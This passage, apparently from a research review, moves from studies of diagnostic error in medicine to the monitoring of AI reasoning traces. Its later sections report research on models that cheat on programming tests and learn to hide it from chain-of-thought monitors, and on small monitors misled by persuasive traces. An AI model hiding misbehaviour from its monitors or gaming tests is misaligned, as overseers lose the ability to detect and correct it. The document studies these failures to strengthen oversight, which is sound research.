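This explanation fits the results, but it is a little too flexible, because whenever reflection fails, one can say that the cases were too easy or too hard for those doctors. It would be more convincing if researchers measured what each doctor knew about the diseases and predicted in advance who would benefit. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* found that no version of the procedure helped beginners, and noted how persistent their first diagnoses were. Other researchers have found benefits for students in their final years.

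The largest negative result comes from *Comparing diagnostic performance and the utility of clinical vignette-based assessment* (2013), in which Ilgen and colleagues compared two sets of instructions with 393 students, trainees and senior doctors. One told people to trust their first impression. The other told them to list the three most likely diagnoses, then write down which findings supported each one and which it didn't explain. Both led to similar accuracy.

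Mamede and Schmidt reply that this was a different procedure. In theirs, the doctor commits to a single diagnosis, then thinks of alternatives because some findings don't fit it. They argue that having to list three candidates at the start makes an unexpected idea less likely. This difference could well matter, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and they agree that researchers still need to compare different instructions directly. Most of the research on their procedure comes from their own group.

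Time is another obstacle. Structured reflection took five to seven minutes per case in the studies with the largest gains, so a busy doctor would have to recognize her hard cases and save it for those. The residents in Hamilton had some sense of which cases were hard, but not enough to question most of their wrong diagnoses.

### Warnings about bias and lists of diseases

An easier approach is to teach doctors about cognitive biases so that they catch their own mistakes. Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020) find in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* that such courses teach people to name and recognize biases. Whether the courses prevent mistakes is much less clear. In one trial, training medical students in strategies against bias did not reduce their errors on computer-based cases. In another, a workshop for family medicine residents did not make them better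 at recognizing their own risk of bias in the clinic.

There are exceptions. Mental health professionals who had learned about specific errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children made fewer of them. But the test cases targeted those same errors, and the training concerned one diagnosis, so it was closer to medical knowledge than to general advice about thinking.

General reminders to slow down have done no better. In the Canadian trial by Norman and colleagues, residents told to be careful took longer but were no more accurate. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a more specific reminder, the word SLOW, whose letters prompted doctors to ask whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite might be true and what the worst case would be. Doctors who tried it in interviews liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful.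 In a randomized online trial, the group that used it solved an average of 2.8 of 10 cases, compared with 3.1 for the group that did not.

About three quarters of the people who started that trial dropped out or gave unusable answers, which left 37 in each group instead of the 84 the researchers wanted. The result is still informative, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer correct answers out of ten to 0.45 more, which excludes the gain of about one that they had hoped for. The reminder also did not slow people down significantly, so some of them may have clicked through the prompts without thinking.

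A list of diseases to consider works differently, because it can supply the answer the doctor missed. AHRQ, the US government agency for research on health care quality, has compared the two kinds of checklist. In an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues, medical students diagnosed cases more accurately with a list of possible diagnoses for each case, but a general checklist against bias did not help significantly. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the general checklist, because it asked whether the student had obtained a complete medical history, and students working from a written case can't obtain more history. In another study that AHRQ lists, accuracy was 41.9% without a list of possible diagnoses and 50.1% with one.

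Other trials found no clear benefit from checklists. When researchers tested both kinds on ECG reading, neither significantly improved performance, although earlier studies by some of the same researchers had found that specific checklists helped. Khan, Mahboob and Ahmad (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors*, gave checklists to 18 of 36 trainee surgeons in Peshawar. Those with checklists made slightly fewer errors, but the groups were far too small to detect a modest effect.

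A list of possible diagnoses can help only if the right disease is on it and the doctor knows enough to recognize the disease once reminded. Researchers running an experiment know the answer and can make sure to include it, but a list for use in a clinic has to cover chest pain or jaundice in general, and a complete one may be too long to use. Timing may also matter. When Kourtidis and colleagues showed family doctors a list early, those who found their own diagnosis on it became less likely to change it.

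*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) combined 26 studies of checklists and similar aids and estimated that they improve accuracy slightly. Teaching people about the diseases themselves may help more. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria), 91 residents practiced telling apart either diseases that cause jaundice or diseases that cause chronic diarrhea. The training taught them which findings distinguish one disease from another and never mentioned bias. The residents later saw a case that could mislead them when they diagnosed a similar-looking one. Those who had not practiced on that group of diseases were twice as likely to give the misleading diagnosis as those who had.

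### Reviewers who know how the case ended

Hospitals also look for mistakes by having experts review cases after something has gone wrong. In Zwaan and colleagues' experiment, experts could hardly agree on which biases a case contained, but they found twice as many when they knew the diagnosis was wrong. The doctor had done the same things whatever the final test showed. Each case had two about equally likely diagnoses, so either choice was reasonable on the evidence.

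Hindsight bias makes reviews a poor guide to what a doctor should have done differently. It may also help explain why bias training has disappointing results. If experts can't agree on the biases in a finished case, a doctor has little chance of spotting her own while still making the diagnosis.

Reviewers do better with a more concrete question. For *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, pairs of family doctors reviewed 2,057 consultations at 21 English practices and asked whether the doctor had missed a chance to make the diagnosis from the evidence available. They found at least a possible missed chance in 89 consultations, or 4.3%. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.63, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is respectable, but it doesn't rule out hindsight bias, because two reviewers who both know how an illness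 turned out may agree partly for that reason.

The simplest remedy is to hide the outcome from the reviewer until she has read the record up to the decision and written down what she would have done. Researchers can also set the standard in advance. *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, for example, defined the correct diagnostic process for each case before collecting any data.

### A second reader

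A second doctor can catch a mistake that the first can't see, if she doesn't make the same one. Suppose two radiologists each miss 20 of every 100 cancers on screening mammograms. If their misses were unrelated, both would overlook only 4 of the 100. The real figure will be higher, because a faint tumor is hard for everyone to see. Still, dermatologists were poor at predicting one another's errors, which suggests that many errors are particular to the doctor who makes them.

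Second readings can also lead to more false alarms. If each radiologist wrongly flags 5 of every 100 healthy women, and the clinic calls back everyone whom either radiologist flags, nearly 10 of the 100 could get a needless appointment. Clinics therefore need some way to settle disagreements, such as a discussion or a third reader.

The benefit depends on the second reader forming her own opinion. If she reads the first report before looking at the image, it may influence what she sees, as the suggestive notes did with the doubtful chest X-rays. Nobody can then tell from her signature whether she agrees because of the image or the report. Seeing the first report can also help, since it can direct her to a doubtful spot that she would have missed. A department could get much of both benefits by having her record her own reading before she sees the first report and then compare the two.

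Hartigan and colleagues cite a study by Duijm in which additional independent readings of screening mammograms modestly increased the number of breast cancers found. Second opinions on X-rays and tissue samples have had more variable results. In emergency medicine, a study linked systematic cross-checks between doctors to a lower risk of harm to patients. These findings support using a second reader, but they don't measure how much of the benefit comes from hiding the first opinion from that reader. The evidence for hiding it comes mainly from the experiments with suggested diagnoses.

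### Does contrary evidence make the difference?

Checks tend to work better when they give the doctor something she didn't already have in mind, such as a finding that doesn't fit her diagnosis, the name of another disease or the opinion of someone who hasn't heard hers, than when they only tell her to be careful. In *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, a review of earlier studies, Mamede and Schmidt (2017) similarly concluded that reflection helped most when instructions confronted doctors with evidence from the case.

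Mamede's group then tested this directly, and the result was not what they expected. Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020), in *Think Twice*, gave eight difficult cases to 167 physicians who had just taken the Swiss examination in internal medicine. Everyone made a quick diagnosis, returned to the case and gave a final one. The researchers randomly assigned what the physicians had to write down on the second look:

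| Task on the second look | Average time on it | First score (out of 1) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the final diagnosis | 79 seconds | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Findings for the first diagnosis | 108 seconds | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Findings against it | 117 seconds | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Findings for and against it | 129 seconds | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Overall, accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26, and the four groups did not differ significantly. Physicians who looked for contrary evidence gained no more than those who looked for support. With about 40 people in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, and the group with no writing task did gain the least. Its improvement of 0.02 is close to the 0.01, on the same scale, that the Hamilton residents gained when they were free to take a second look.

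Mamede and colleagues point out that they didn't ask anyone to name an alternative diagnosis, which is part of the full procedure. This may be the important omission, because a physician who notices that the patient is too old for a first attack of asthma has a reason to doubt her diagnosis but still needs another disease to replace it with. Contrary evidence seems most useful when it comes with a specific alternative, which a list or an independent colleague can supply if the doctor can't think of one. No experiment has yet compared all of these approaches on the same cases.

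## How monitors should read reasoning that may have come after the answer

A colleague who doubts a doctor's diagnosis can examine the patient, but a monitor often has little besides the model's output and its reasoning trace. The model may have written that trace to justify an answer it had already reached. The trace is still worth reading, but how to read it depends on whether the answer came first.

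### The case for reading traces

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect signs of misconduct in traces. A model can't do some tasks without writing out its reasoning, and it tends to write out its reasoning on other tasks even when it doesn't have to. The second reason is weaker, because a model might lose the habit, for example if developers reward short traces. Korbak and colleagues think the most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to outside computers, will probably take enough planning to need written steps, but they admit that this is an open question.

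METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a test of the first reason. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave models math problems that they had failed in all of ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue, and its use of the clue stood in for the kind of reasoning a monitor would want to detect. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer away, while others took work to use, such as an email explaining that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser about a donkey eating pasta.

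In 21,272 traces where the model needed to write in order to work out the clue, METR found only three in which it may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue. Doing either was enough to pass, which is a looser standard than in most hint experiments, where a trace fails if it doesn't mention the hint. In METR's made-up example, the model writes that it saw a multiplication in a dream, then carries out the clue's arithmetic. The model is lying about the dream, but a reader can still see where the answer came from. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that failing to mention a hint does not by itself make a trace unfaithful.

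METR also showed the traces, without the clues, to OpenAI's o3 and asked whether the model that wrote them had solved each problem itself or used a clue. o3 detected 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue and correctly ruled out clue use in 96.2% of the others. It did about as well when the clues were simple enough for the model to understand without writing anything, so incomplete traces were still informative.

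The test was easier than real monitoring in two ways. The models usually ignored clues, so METR wrote an unnatural prompt to make them use clues reliably, which may also have made them write about the clues more. The models also couldn't solve the problems without the clues, so a correct answer without a proper derivation probably looked suspicious. It would be harder to catch a model using a clue on a problem it could have solved itself.

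Even a detector this good raises many false alarms if misconduct is rare. If 100 of 100,000 traces involved misconduct, it would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 others. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where it is easy to have the model try again.

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI have proposed a way to measure monitorability, which Bürger and colleagues report they define as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of a model's actions. This could be what influenced an answer, which steps the model took, or whether its code cheats on a test. A trace can omit a great deal and still allow good predictions, so *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability and faithfulness as separate. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues,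 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions alone.

### When a necessary trace is incomplete or wrong

METR's result seems to conflict with that of Bürger and colleagues, whose models needed a trace to reach the diagnosis but almost never cited the patient's sex as a factor. The results may differ because METR's models had to use part of the trace to work through the clue, whereas a patient's sex can influence a diagnosis without the model reasoning about it at length.

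Bürger and colleagues tested how the patient's sex affected a model's diagnosis. They took traces that the model had written without knowing the sex, stopped each one where the answer had settled, and only then revealed the sex. Revealing it that late had about 7% of the usual effect. So the patient's sex affected the diagnosis mostly through the written reasoning, even though the model rarely gave it as a reason. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive tokens on what a monitor is looking for. If so, a monitor is more likely to catch an elaborate plan than a slight bias.

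A trace can also help a model find the right answer even when the derivation it gives is wrong. In September 2026, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reported on small models trained from scratch on artificial word problems, which a program can check step by step. One problem asks how many organs a salt marsh has, given facts about its manatees and their glands. On the longest problems, which took 23 operations, the model that wrote traces got 58.0% right, while a model trained to answer without a trace got 17.7%, little better than always answering zero. Yet 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. Just over half of the invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader could catch the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

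Some of these mistakes are nearly harmless. If two quantities both equal 21, a step that uses the wrong one still gets the right result, but the program rejects it. The models were also tiny by current standards and were trained only on problems of up to 15 operations. On problems with 15 operations, only 0.5% of correct answers had invalid traces. A monitor that had learned to trust traces on familiar problems would therefore have trusted them too much on harder ones.

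### How much a sound-looking trace is worth

A convincing trace is good evidence for an answer only if the model seldom writes equally convincing traces for wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. A reader who knows nothing else should give any one of its answers an 80% chance of being right.

| | Right answers with a sound-looking trace | Wrong answers with a sound-looking trace | Chance that such an answer is right |
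|---|---|---|---|
| The model seldom justifies wrong answers well | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 72/76 = 0.95 |
| The model can justify almost anything | 76 of 80 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 76/92 = 0.83 |

The reader sees the same kind of text from both models. With the first model, it multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 90/20, or 4.5. With the second, it multiplies them by 95/80, or about 1.2, so the reader learns almost nothing.

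Checking the reasons can bring the probability back up. Suppose the reader checks all 92 sound-looking traces from the second model, rejects 12 of the 16 that support wrong answers, and mistakenly rejects 4 of the 76 that support right ones. That leaves 72 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so the probability that a remaining answer is right is 0.95 again. Developers could estimate the real rates by giving a model questions with known answers and asking readers who don't know the answers to rate the traces.

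### How explanations persuade people

Many readers seem to give unchecked explanations more weight than this. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment, led by Orson Xu, in which nearly 800 laypeople and primary care physicians used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that wrong advice reduced laypeople's accuracy by 14.6% when they saw only the AI's answer and by 21.1% when a language model also explained it. Correct advice with an explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone did. Explanations thus made laypeople follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

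The physicians were much better than laypeople at resisting wrong advice. Seeing an explanation with the AI's answer didn't make them more accurate than seeing the answer alone, but it did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Medical students appear to be closer to laypeople. In a randomized trial of 111 students, misleading explanations reduced accuracy, and correct ones didn't significantly improve it (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

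Physicians can also be misled by a model's advice, especially if it comes with a reference. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the advice had a supporting citation, they adopted correct recommendations 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. But they resisted wrong recommendations only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the advice, so the wrong answers with supporting citations may have been more plausible to begin with.

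Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a more encouraging result. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the brief answer. The list of five diagnoses did not significantly improve accuracy.

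The researchers think the steps helped radiologists recognize bad advice, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when they came with step-by-step explanations, much less often than with the list (63.3% or 80.0%, depending on whether the explanation was correct) but about as often as with the brief answer (25.0% or 30.6%). Radiologists apparently judged the diagnosis more than the reasons for it, because when the diagnosis was right, they followed the step-by-step advice 94.0% of the time if its explanation contained errors and 90.8% if it did not.

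GPT-4's step-by-step advice was wrong in only 4 of the 20 cases, which is too few to show how well the written steps expose mistakes. It was also right slightly more often than the other advice, though the benefit remained when the researchers adjusted for this. The explanations also may not have recorded GPT-4's reasoning. In the sample the researchers print, GPT-4 gives the diagnosis in the first sentence and then lists the supporting findings.

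Explanations helped people catch an AI's mistakes on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw its explanation and 27.5% when they saw only its prediction. The explanations also led them to agree with more of its right answers. By contrast, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that persuasive explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not improve average accuracy.

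One likely reason for the LSAT result is that readers can check the explanation against the question, which contains nearly all the information they need. A layperson can't check a remark about the texture of a skin lesion this way. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) also concludes that whether people defer to AI depends on the user and the task.

### How traces persuade automated monitors

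*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* found that monitor models can also be misled by a good justification. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to prefer certain behavior, such as choosing an immediate reward over a larger later one, and then gave it principles that required the opposite. In one trace, the model argued that a racist essay would benefit society by angering people and so raising awareness of racism.

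The monitor was an untrained copy of the same model. As training went on, the traces led it to approve more and more violations that it had flagged when it saw only the response. A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in no more than 2 of 60 cases. But developers often use small models as monitors because they are faster and cheaper. Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model doesn't solve the problem, because a small monitor misled by a trace won't mark the case as uncertain.

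These traces may have been faithful records of biased reasoning, in which the model worked from the principles to the answer it already favored. A monitor therefore has to check the argument even with good evidence that the trace is faithful.

The experiment suggests that a monitor should judge the response before seeing the trace, which is easy to arrange. If reading the trace then changes the monitor's verdict from "violation" to "acceptable", the case should go to a stronger monitor or a person to check the reason for the change, which will sometimes be a good one.

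Monitors may also give too much weight to authority. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that a fabricated opinion attributed to a clinician led AI to change about 30% of its initially correct decisions to wrong ones. AI also followed senior clinicians more often than junior ones, even when they were wrong. A monitor might be swayed in the same way by a trace that cites an expert's supposed agreement.

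### Measuring whether the answer needed the trace

Liu and colleagues propose three inexpensive measures of how a model uses its trace. Each compares p, the probability the model gives its answer after its own trace, with p′, the probability it gives the same answer after researchers remove or change the trace. For the measure called Necessity, they remove it and compute

Necessity = (log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′)

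The score approaches 1 if the answer becomes very unlikely without the trace. It is 0 if removing the trace leaves the answer just as likely, as one would expect of a post-hoc justification.

Substantivity uses the same formula, but the researchers replace the trace with one of equal length about an unrelated problem. A score near 0 means the answer didn't depend on those particular words, though the model may have used the extra tokens for computation that the trace doesn't show. For Paraphrasability, they reword the trace and reverse the sign of the formula. A clearly negative score means the answer depended on the exact wording, which could indicate a hidden code.

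To test the measures, Liu and colleagues trained copies of Olmo-3 7B to have known faults. One copy learned to write reasoning for an answer already given in the prompt. On all three test tasks, its Necessity score fell relative to the original model's as training continued. This case was easy to detect because the prompt still contained the answer after the researchers removed the trace. The signal might be less clear for a model that forms an early answer by itself.

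The formula also exaggerates small differences when a model is nearly certain. A trace that raises the probability of an answer from 90% to 99% scores 0.83, while one that raises it from 1% to 90% scores 0.96. The scores are close, although in the first case the model would usually have given the same answer without the trace. Liu and colleagues deal with this partly by comparing each model with its own earlier version. A monitor could also look at the two probabilities directly.

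None of these measures shows whether the trace identifies what decided the answer. Bürger and colleagues measure this with a score from Guan and colleagues, which requires running the model many times with and without a particular fact. Suppose a model gives a certain diagnosis in 50% of runs when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. At least 10 of every 50 diagnoses made with that information, or 20%, then depended on it. If only 2% of the traces give the patient's sex as a reason, the score is 2/20, or 0.1. A score of 1 means the traces give the fact as a reason at least as often as this minimum.

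A model could get a perfect score by citing every fact in the prompt as a reason for its answer, whether or not the fact affected it. The score also can't show which individual answers depended on the fact. Bürger and colleagues generated as many as 2,000 traces for one case under one condition, which is too many for a monitor to repeat for every trace it reads. Developers can still use the method to test a model in advance.

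### A procedure for reading a trace

The experiments on models and the medical research each support part of a procedure for monitors. Its steps have been studied separately, if at all, so the evidence doesn't show how well they work together.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Estimate whether the answer came first, using accuracy without a trace, forced answering or a probe. | Tested on models |
| 2. If it did, read the trace as an argument. Check whether the premises are true and the answer follows from them. | Tested on models as a way to classify errors |
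| 3. Look for contrary evidence that the trace leaves out. | Inferred from medicine |
| 4. Give no credit for length or displayed doubt. | Tested on models |
| 5. Get a second answer from a person or model that hasn't seen the first. | Inferred from medicine |
| 6. Change the order of the options, remove hints and run the model again. | Tested on models |
| 7. Judge the reasoning before learning whether the answer was right. | Inferred from medicine |

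Suppose a hospital's model diagnoses a pulmonary embolism in the woman who became breathless ten days after a hip replacement. In its trace, the model considers pneumonia and heart failure, writes "wait" twice, and settles on an embolism because her left calf is swollen. When the hospital forces an answer before the trace begins, the model gives "pulmonary embolism" in 19 of 20 runs, so it evidently favored that diagnosis strongly from the start.

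A model that leans strongly toward an answer before it starts reasoning may still change its mind. When Esakkiraja and colleagues probed models that were deciding whether to use a tool, the probe's reading before the first written token matched its reading at the end of the trace over 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the decision may have changed during the reasoning. If the hospital's 20 forced answers had been scattered across several diseases, the trace would more likely contain the reasoning that produced the answer, and a reader could look for the step where it went wrong. She would still have to check the derivation, as the word problems about manatees show.

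To check the premises, the reader looks in the patient's record for the swollen calf. If the record doesn't mention one, the model may have invented it. She also has to ask whether a swollen calf after surgery justifies diagnosing an embolism or only ordering a scan.

A monitor can't find omitted evidence by rereading the trace, so she has to go through the patient's record. She might find a fever that the trace never mentioned. She should then ask what other diagnosis, such as pneumonia, could explain it, because contrary evidence seems most useful alongside a specific alternative.

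The two uses of "wait" and the review of other diseases shouldn't reassure her. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B away from using a tool, and in one set of requests the model kept its original decision in 55 of 100 cases. Its traces in those cases still more than doubled in length, from an average of 208 tokens to 477. The probes on DeepSeek-R1 likewise showed that a monitor can learn little about any one trace from the doubt displayed in it.

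The second opinion should come from a doctor or a different model, not another copy of the same model. The skin experiment supports hiding the first answer from human readers. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people in it relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own view.

If the referring doctor wrote "probably a clot", the hospital can delete the remark and run the model again. A different diagnosis would show that the remark mattered, but the same diagnosis would be less informative, because the surgery and the swollen calf might have been enough to produce it. The reader should write down her verdict before the scan results arrive, to avoid hindsight bias.

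No hospital could do all this for every patient. But developers can do the first and sixth steps in advance for categories of questions, and tell readers where early answers and hidden influences are common. Checking the reasons and getting a second opinion take time for each answer, so overseers should save them for cases where a mistake would do serious harm.

### Why not flag every answer-first trace?

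Sending every answer-first trace to a human reviewer would be simpler, but it would produce far too many flags on easy questions. In 41% of DeepSeek-R1's traces on a standard exam, a probe detected a confident answer at every step. If a monitor flagged 41% of 10,000 similar traces a day, reviewers would have 4,100 to read. If 10 of the 10,000 involved misconduct and the monitor flagged all 10, reviewers would read 410 traces for each case of misconduct they found.

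Most of the flagged answers would probably be right, because models often don't need a trace on easy questions. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* trained one model to answer word problems without a trace, and it got 87.6% right on problems no longer than those in its training. Another model learned to write traces for entirely different problems but still got 82% right, including nearly every problem with up to four operations. A reviewer who saw a flag on one of these traces would mostly learn that the problem was easy.

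The rule would also miss some of the worst cases, such as those where a model doesn't disclose that a patient's sex influenced a diagnosis it could reach only by writing out its reasoning. Knowing whether the answer came first is more useful for deciding how to read a trace than for deciding whether to flag it.

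## Training models so that their written reasoning shows how they decided

A monitor depends on the traces a model writes, so developers can help by training the model to write traces that better show how it decided. Ordinary training does little to encourage this.

### Why a reward for correct answers isn't enough

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model makes several attempts at a question, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Training reinforces every sentence of a successful attempt, even if the model had its answer by the second sentence and then wrote thirty more. A correct answer gets the same reward whether or not the trace explains the decision.

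In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 40 kinds of reasoning problem, mainly with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They cut each trace off at every token and compared the probability of the final answer at that point with its probability after the whole trace. The average difference is close to zero if the model has its answer before it starts writing. This average fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On one task, rearranging a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its traces shrank to vague plans.

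The model apparently didn't need a trace for many of these tasks. Yu and colleagues also trained it to answer directly. On tasks where the traces had ended up both unused and uninformative, answering directly was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than writing a trace first. On the other tasks, writing a trace first was 18 points more accurate.

Models may come to depend on their traces less often. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after their initial training reason better without a trace. Reinforcement learning can also give a model more control over what its trace contains. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

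Training a model on a few good examples before reinforcement learning can make its answers depend more on its written reasoning. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight tasks where the model had not been using its traces. The examples were traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, which they had told to explain each step as if to a student. With 64 examples, the dependence score reached about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 without them, and accuracy was also higher. Adding the dependence score to the reward also raised it, without lowering accuracy. But a model could raise that score just by getting worse at answering when someone cuts its reasoning short, which wouldn't help a reader.

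### What happens when training penalizes a trace

Developers could instead have a monitor read the traces during training and withhold the reward when it finds misconduct. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned against this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). According to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, they found that such training can teach a model to keep misbehaving while making the misbehavior harder to detect in its trace.

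Suppose a model can always pass a programming test by cheating but passes only 30% of the time when it tries to solve the problem honestly. A pass earns one point, and the monitor takes the point away if the trace mentions cheating. Cheating and mentioning it then earns nothing, honest work earns 0.3 on average, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. Training will favor cheating without mentioning it if the model ever tries it.

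The damage may not show up in standard tests. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses how OpenAI mistakenly graded some traces, including a small share of those used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood describes a hypothetical model that mentions misaligned goals in 0.1% of its traces and learns from the grading to stop mentioning them. If nothing else in its traces changes, its monitorability score stays the same. Redwood thinks OpenAI's staff may well know that this didn't happen, but the public evidence doesn't rule it out.

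### Removing what comes after the answer

In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) try to stop models from continuing to write after they have the answer. For their method, ProFIL, they start with an unmodified model and use forced answering to find the first point in each trace where it would give the correct answer. They label every later step as surplus and train a probe to detect surplus steps from the model's activations.

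During reinforcement learning, a frozen copy of the original model reads each attempt, and the probe estimates the probability that each step is surplus. If p̄ is the average of these probabilities and τ is a threshold, then

reward = 1 if the answer is correct and p̄ < τ, and 0 otherwise.

An attempt with too much surplus therefore earns nothing, even if its answer is right. Parekh and Goyal set τ at 0.2 for programming and 0.5 elsewhere. They used two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The clearest results came from 131 programming problems, where they also tried a simple penalty on length:

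| Training | Traces flagged by the probe | Problems solved | Average trace, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 26.7% | 21.4% | 12,382 |
| With a length penalty | 37.4% | 22.9% | 11,349 |
| With ProFIL | 7.6% | 18.3% | 11,875 |

The length penalty produced the shortest traces but the most flags, so brevity alone isn't enough. ProFIL's model solved 24 problems instead of 28, a difference that could be due to chance. Parekh and Goyal report an accuracy gain from 30% to 37%, but those figures come from the best points during training rather than from the finished models.

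They also report that ProFIL reduced surplus reasoning by 11% to 100% across four kinds of task. The 100% reduction was on grade-school mathematics, where flagged traces fell from three in 500 to none. The 11% reduction was on tool use, where the confidence intervals overlap. A separate model, GPT-4.1, rated 73% of programming traces as faithful with ProFIL and 49% without it. But when a judge compared programming traces in pairs, it found the one produced without ProFIL more padded only 57% of the time. Each result comes from a single training run.

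The method takes fairly little computing time. Scoring a programming attempt took about 0.3 seconds, while the training update for such an attempt took about 0.5.

Parekh and Goyal also considered whether a model could learn to hide its surplus reasoning from the probe. Because the probe reads the activations of a frozen copy, the model can't evade it by rearranging its own. It could still learn to write text that registers as undecided in the frozen copy. To check for this, they forced answers again on the programming problems, and the probe still separated the two kinds of trace perfectly.

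A more basic problem is that the labels depend on knowing the right answer. A model doesn't have that information when it first reaches a correct answer, so checking the answer is sensible, but ProFIL counts the check as surplus. ProFIL does leave room for correcting mistakes. In one case, a model answered 1,200, then subtracted the reach of a dragon's flames, which it had left out, and got 200. Only the text after that counted against it. But a model that loses reward for rechecking right answers may also recheck fewer wrong ones.

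ProFIL also doesn't train a model to disclose anything. If a hint settled the answer in the first line, the ideal ProFIL trace would be short but might not mention the hint.

### Making the trace predict the output

*Monitorability Is Trainable* rewards traces for carrying information about what the model goes on to do. The model writes n traces for the same prompt x, each followed by an output. For an output o that followed trace z, the reward is

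(1/|o|) · [log p(o | x, z) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ))]

where |o| is the output's length in tokens. The formula compares the probability of the output after its own trace with its average probability after all n traces. Suppose there are four traces, and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after all four, the reward is zero, because it made no difference which trace the model wrote.

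This training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor it could learn to evade. The model could still earn the reward by inventing a private code, so the researchers also penalize it for changing which outputs follow a given trace. They concentrate the training on the least informative traces, because traces can be informative on average even when some are very poor.

One test started with a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor, much as Baker and colleagues would predict. It cheated in 86.3% of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, it cheated in 26.6% of attempts, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating but still missed most of it. The share of real solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. Rewarding longer traces instead raised detection to only 3.9%, so length doesn't explain the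 gain.

The benefits are less certain for models with ordinary traces. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from a partial trace whether the model would respond safely. But the share of GPT-OSS 120B's traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the answer rose only from 41.9% to 43.4% or 45.5%, depending on the settings. Both increases are well within the margin of error. The researchers say others still need to test whether the gains survive further training and deliberate evasion.

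A trace can also predict an answer without revealing what caused it. If a hint leads a model to choose B, a trace that argues for B with made-up reasons predicts the answer as well as one that mentions the hint. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly object that this kind of reward can favor information unrelated to what the monitor is looking for.

### Rewarding traces that name an influence

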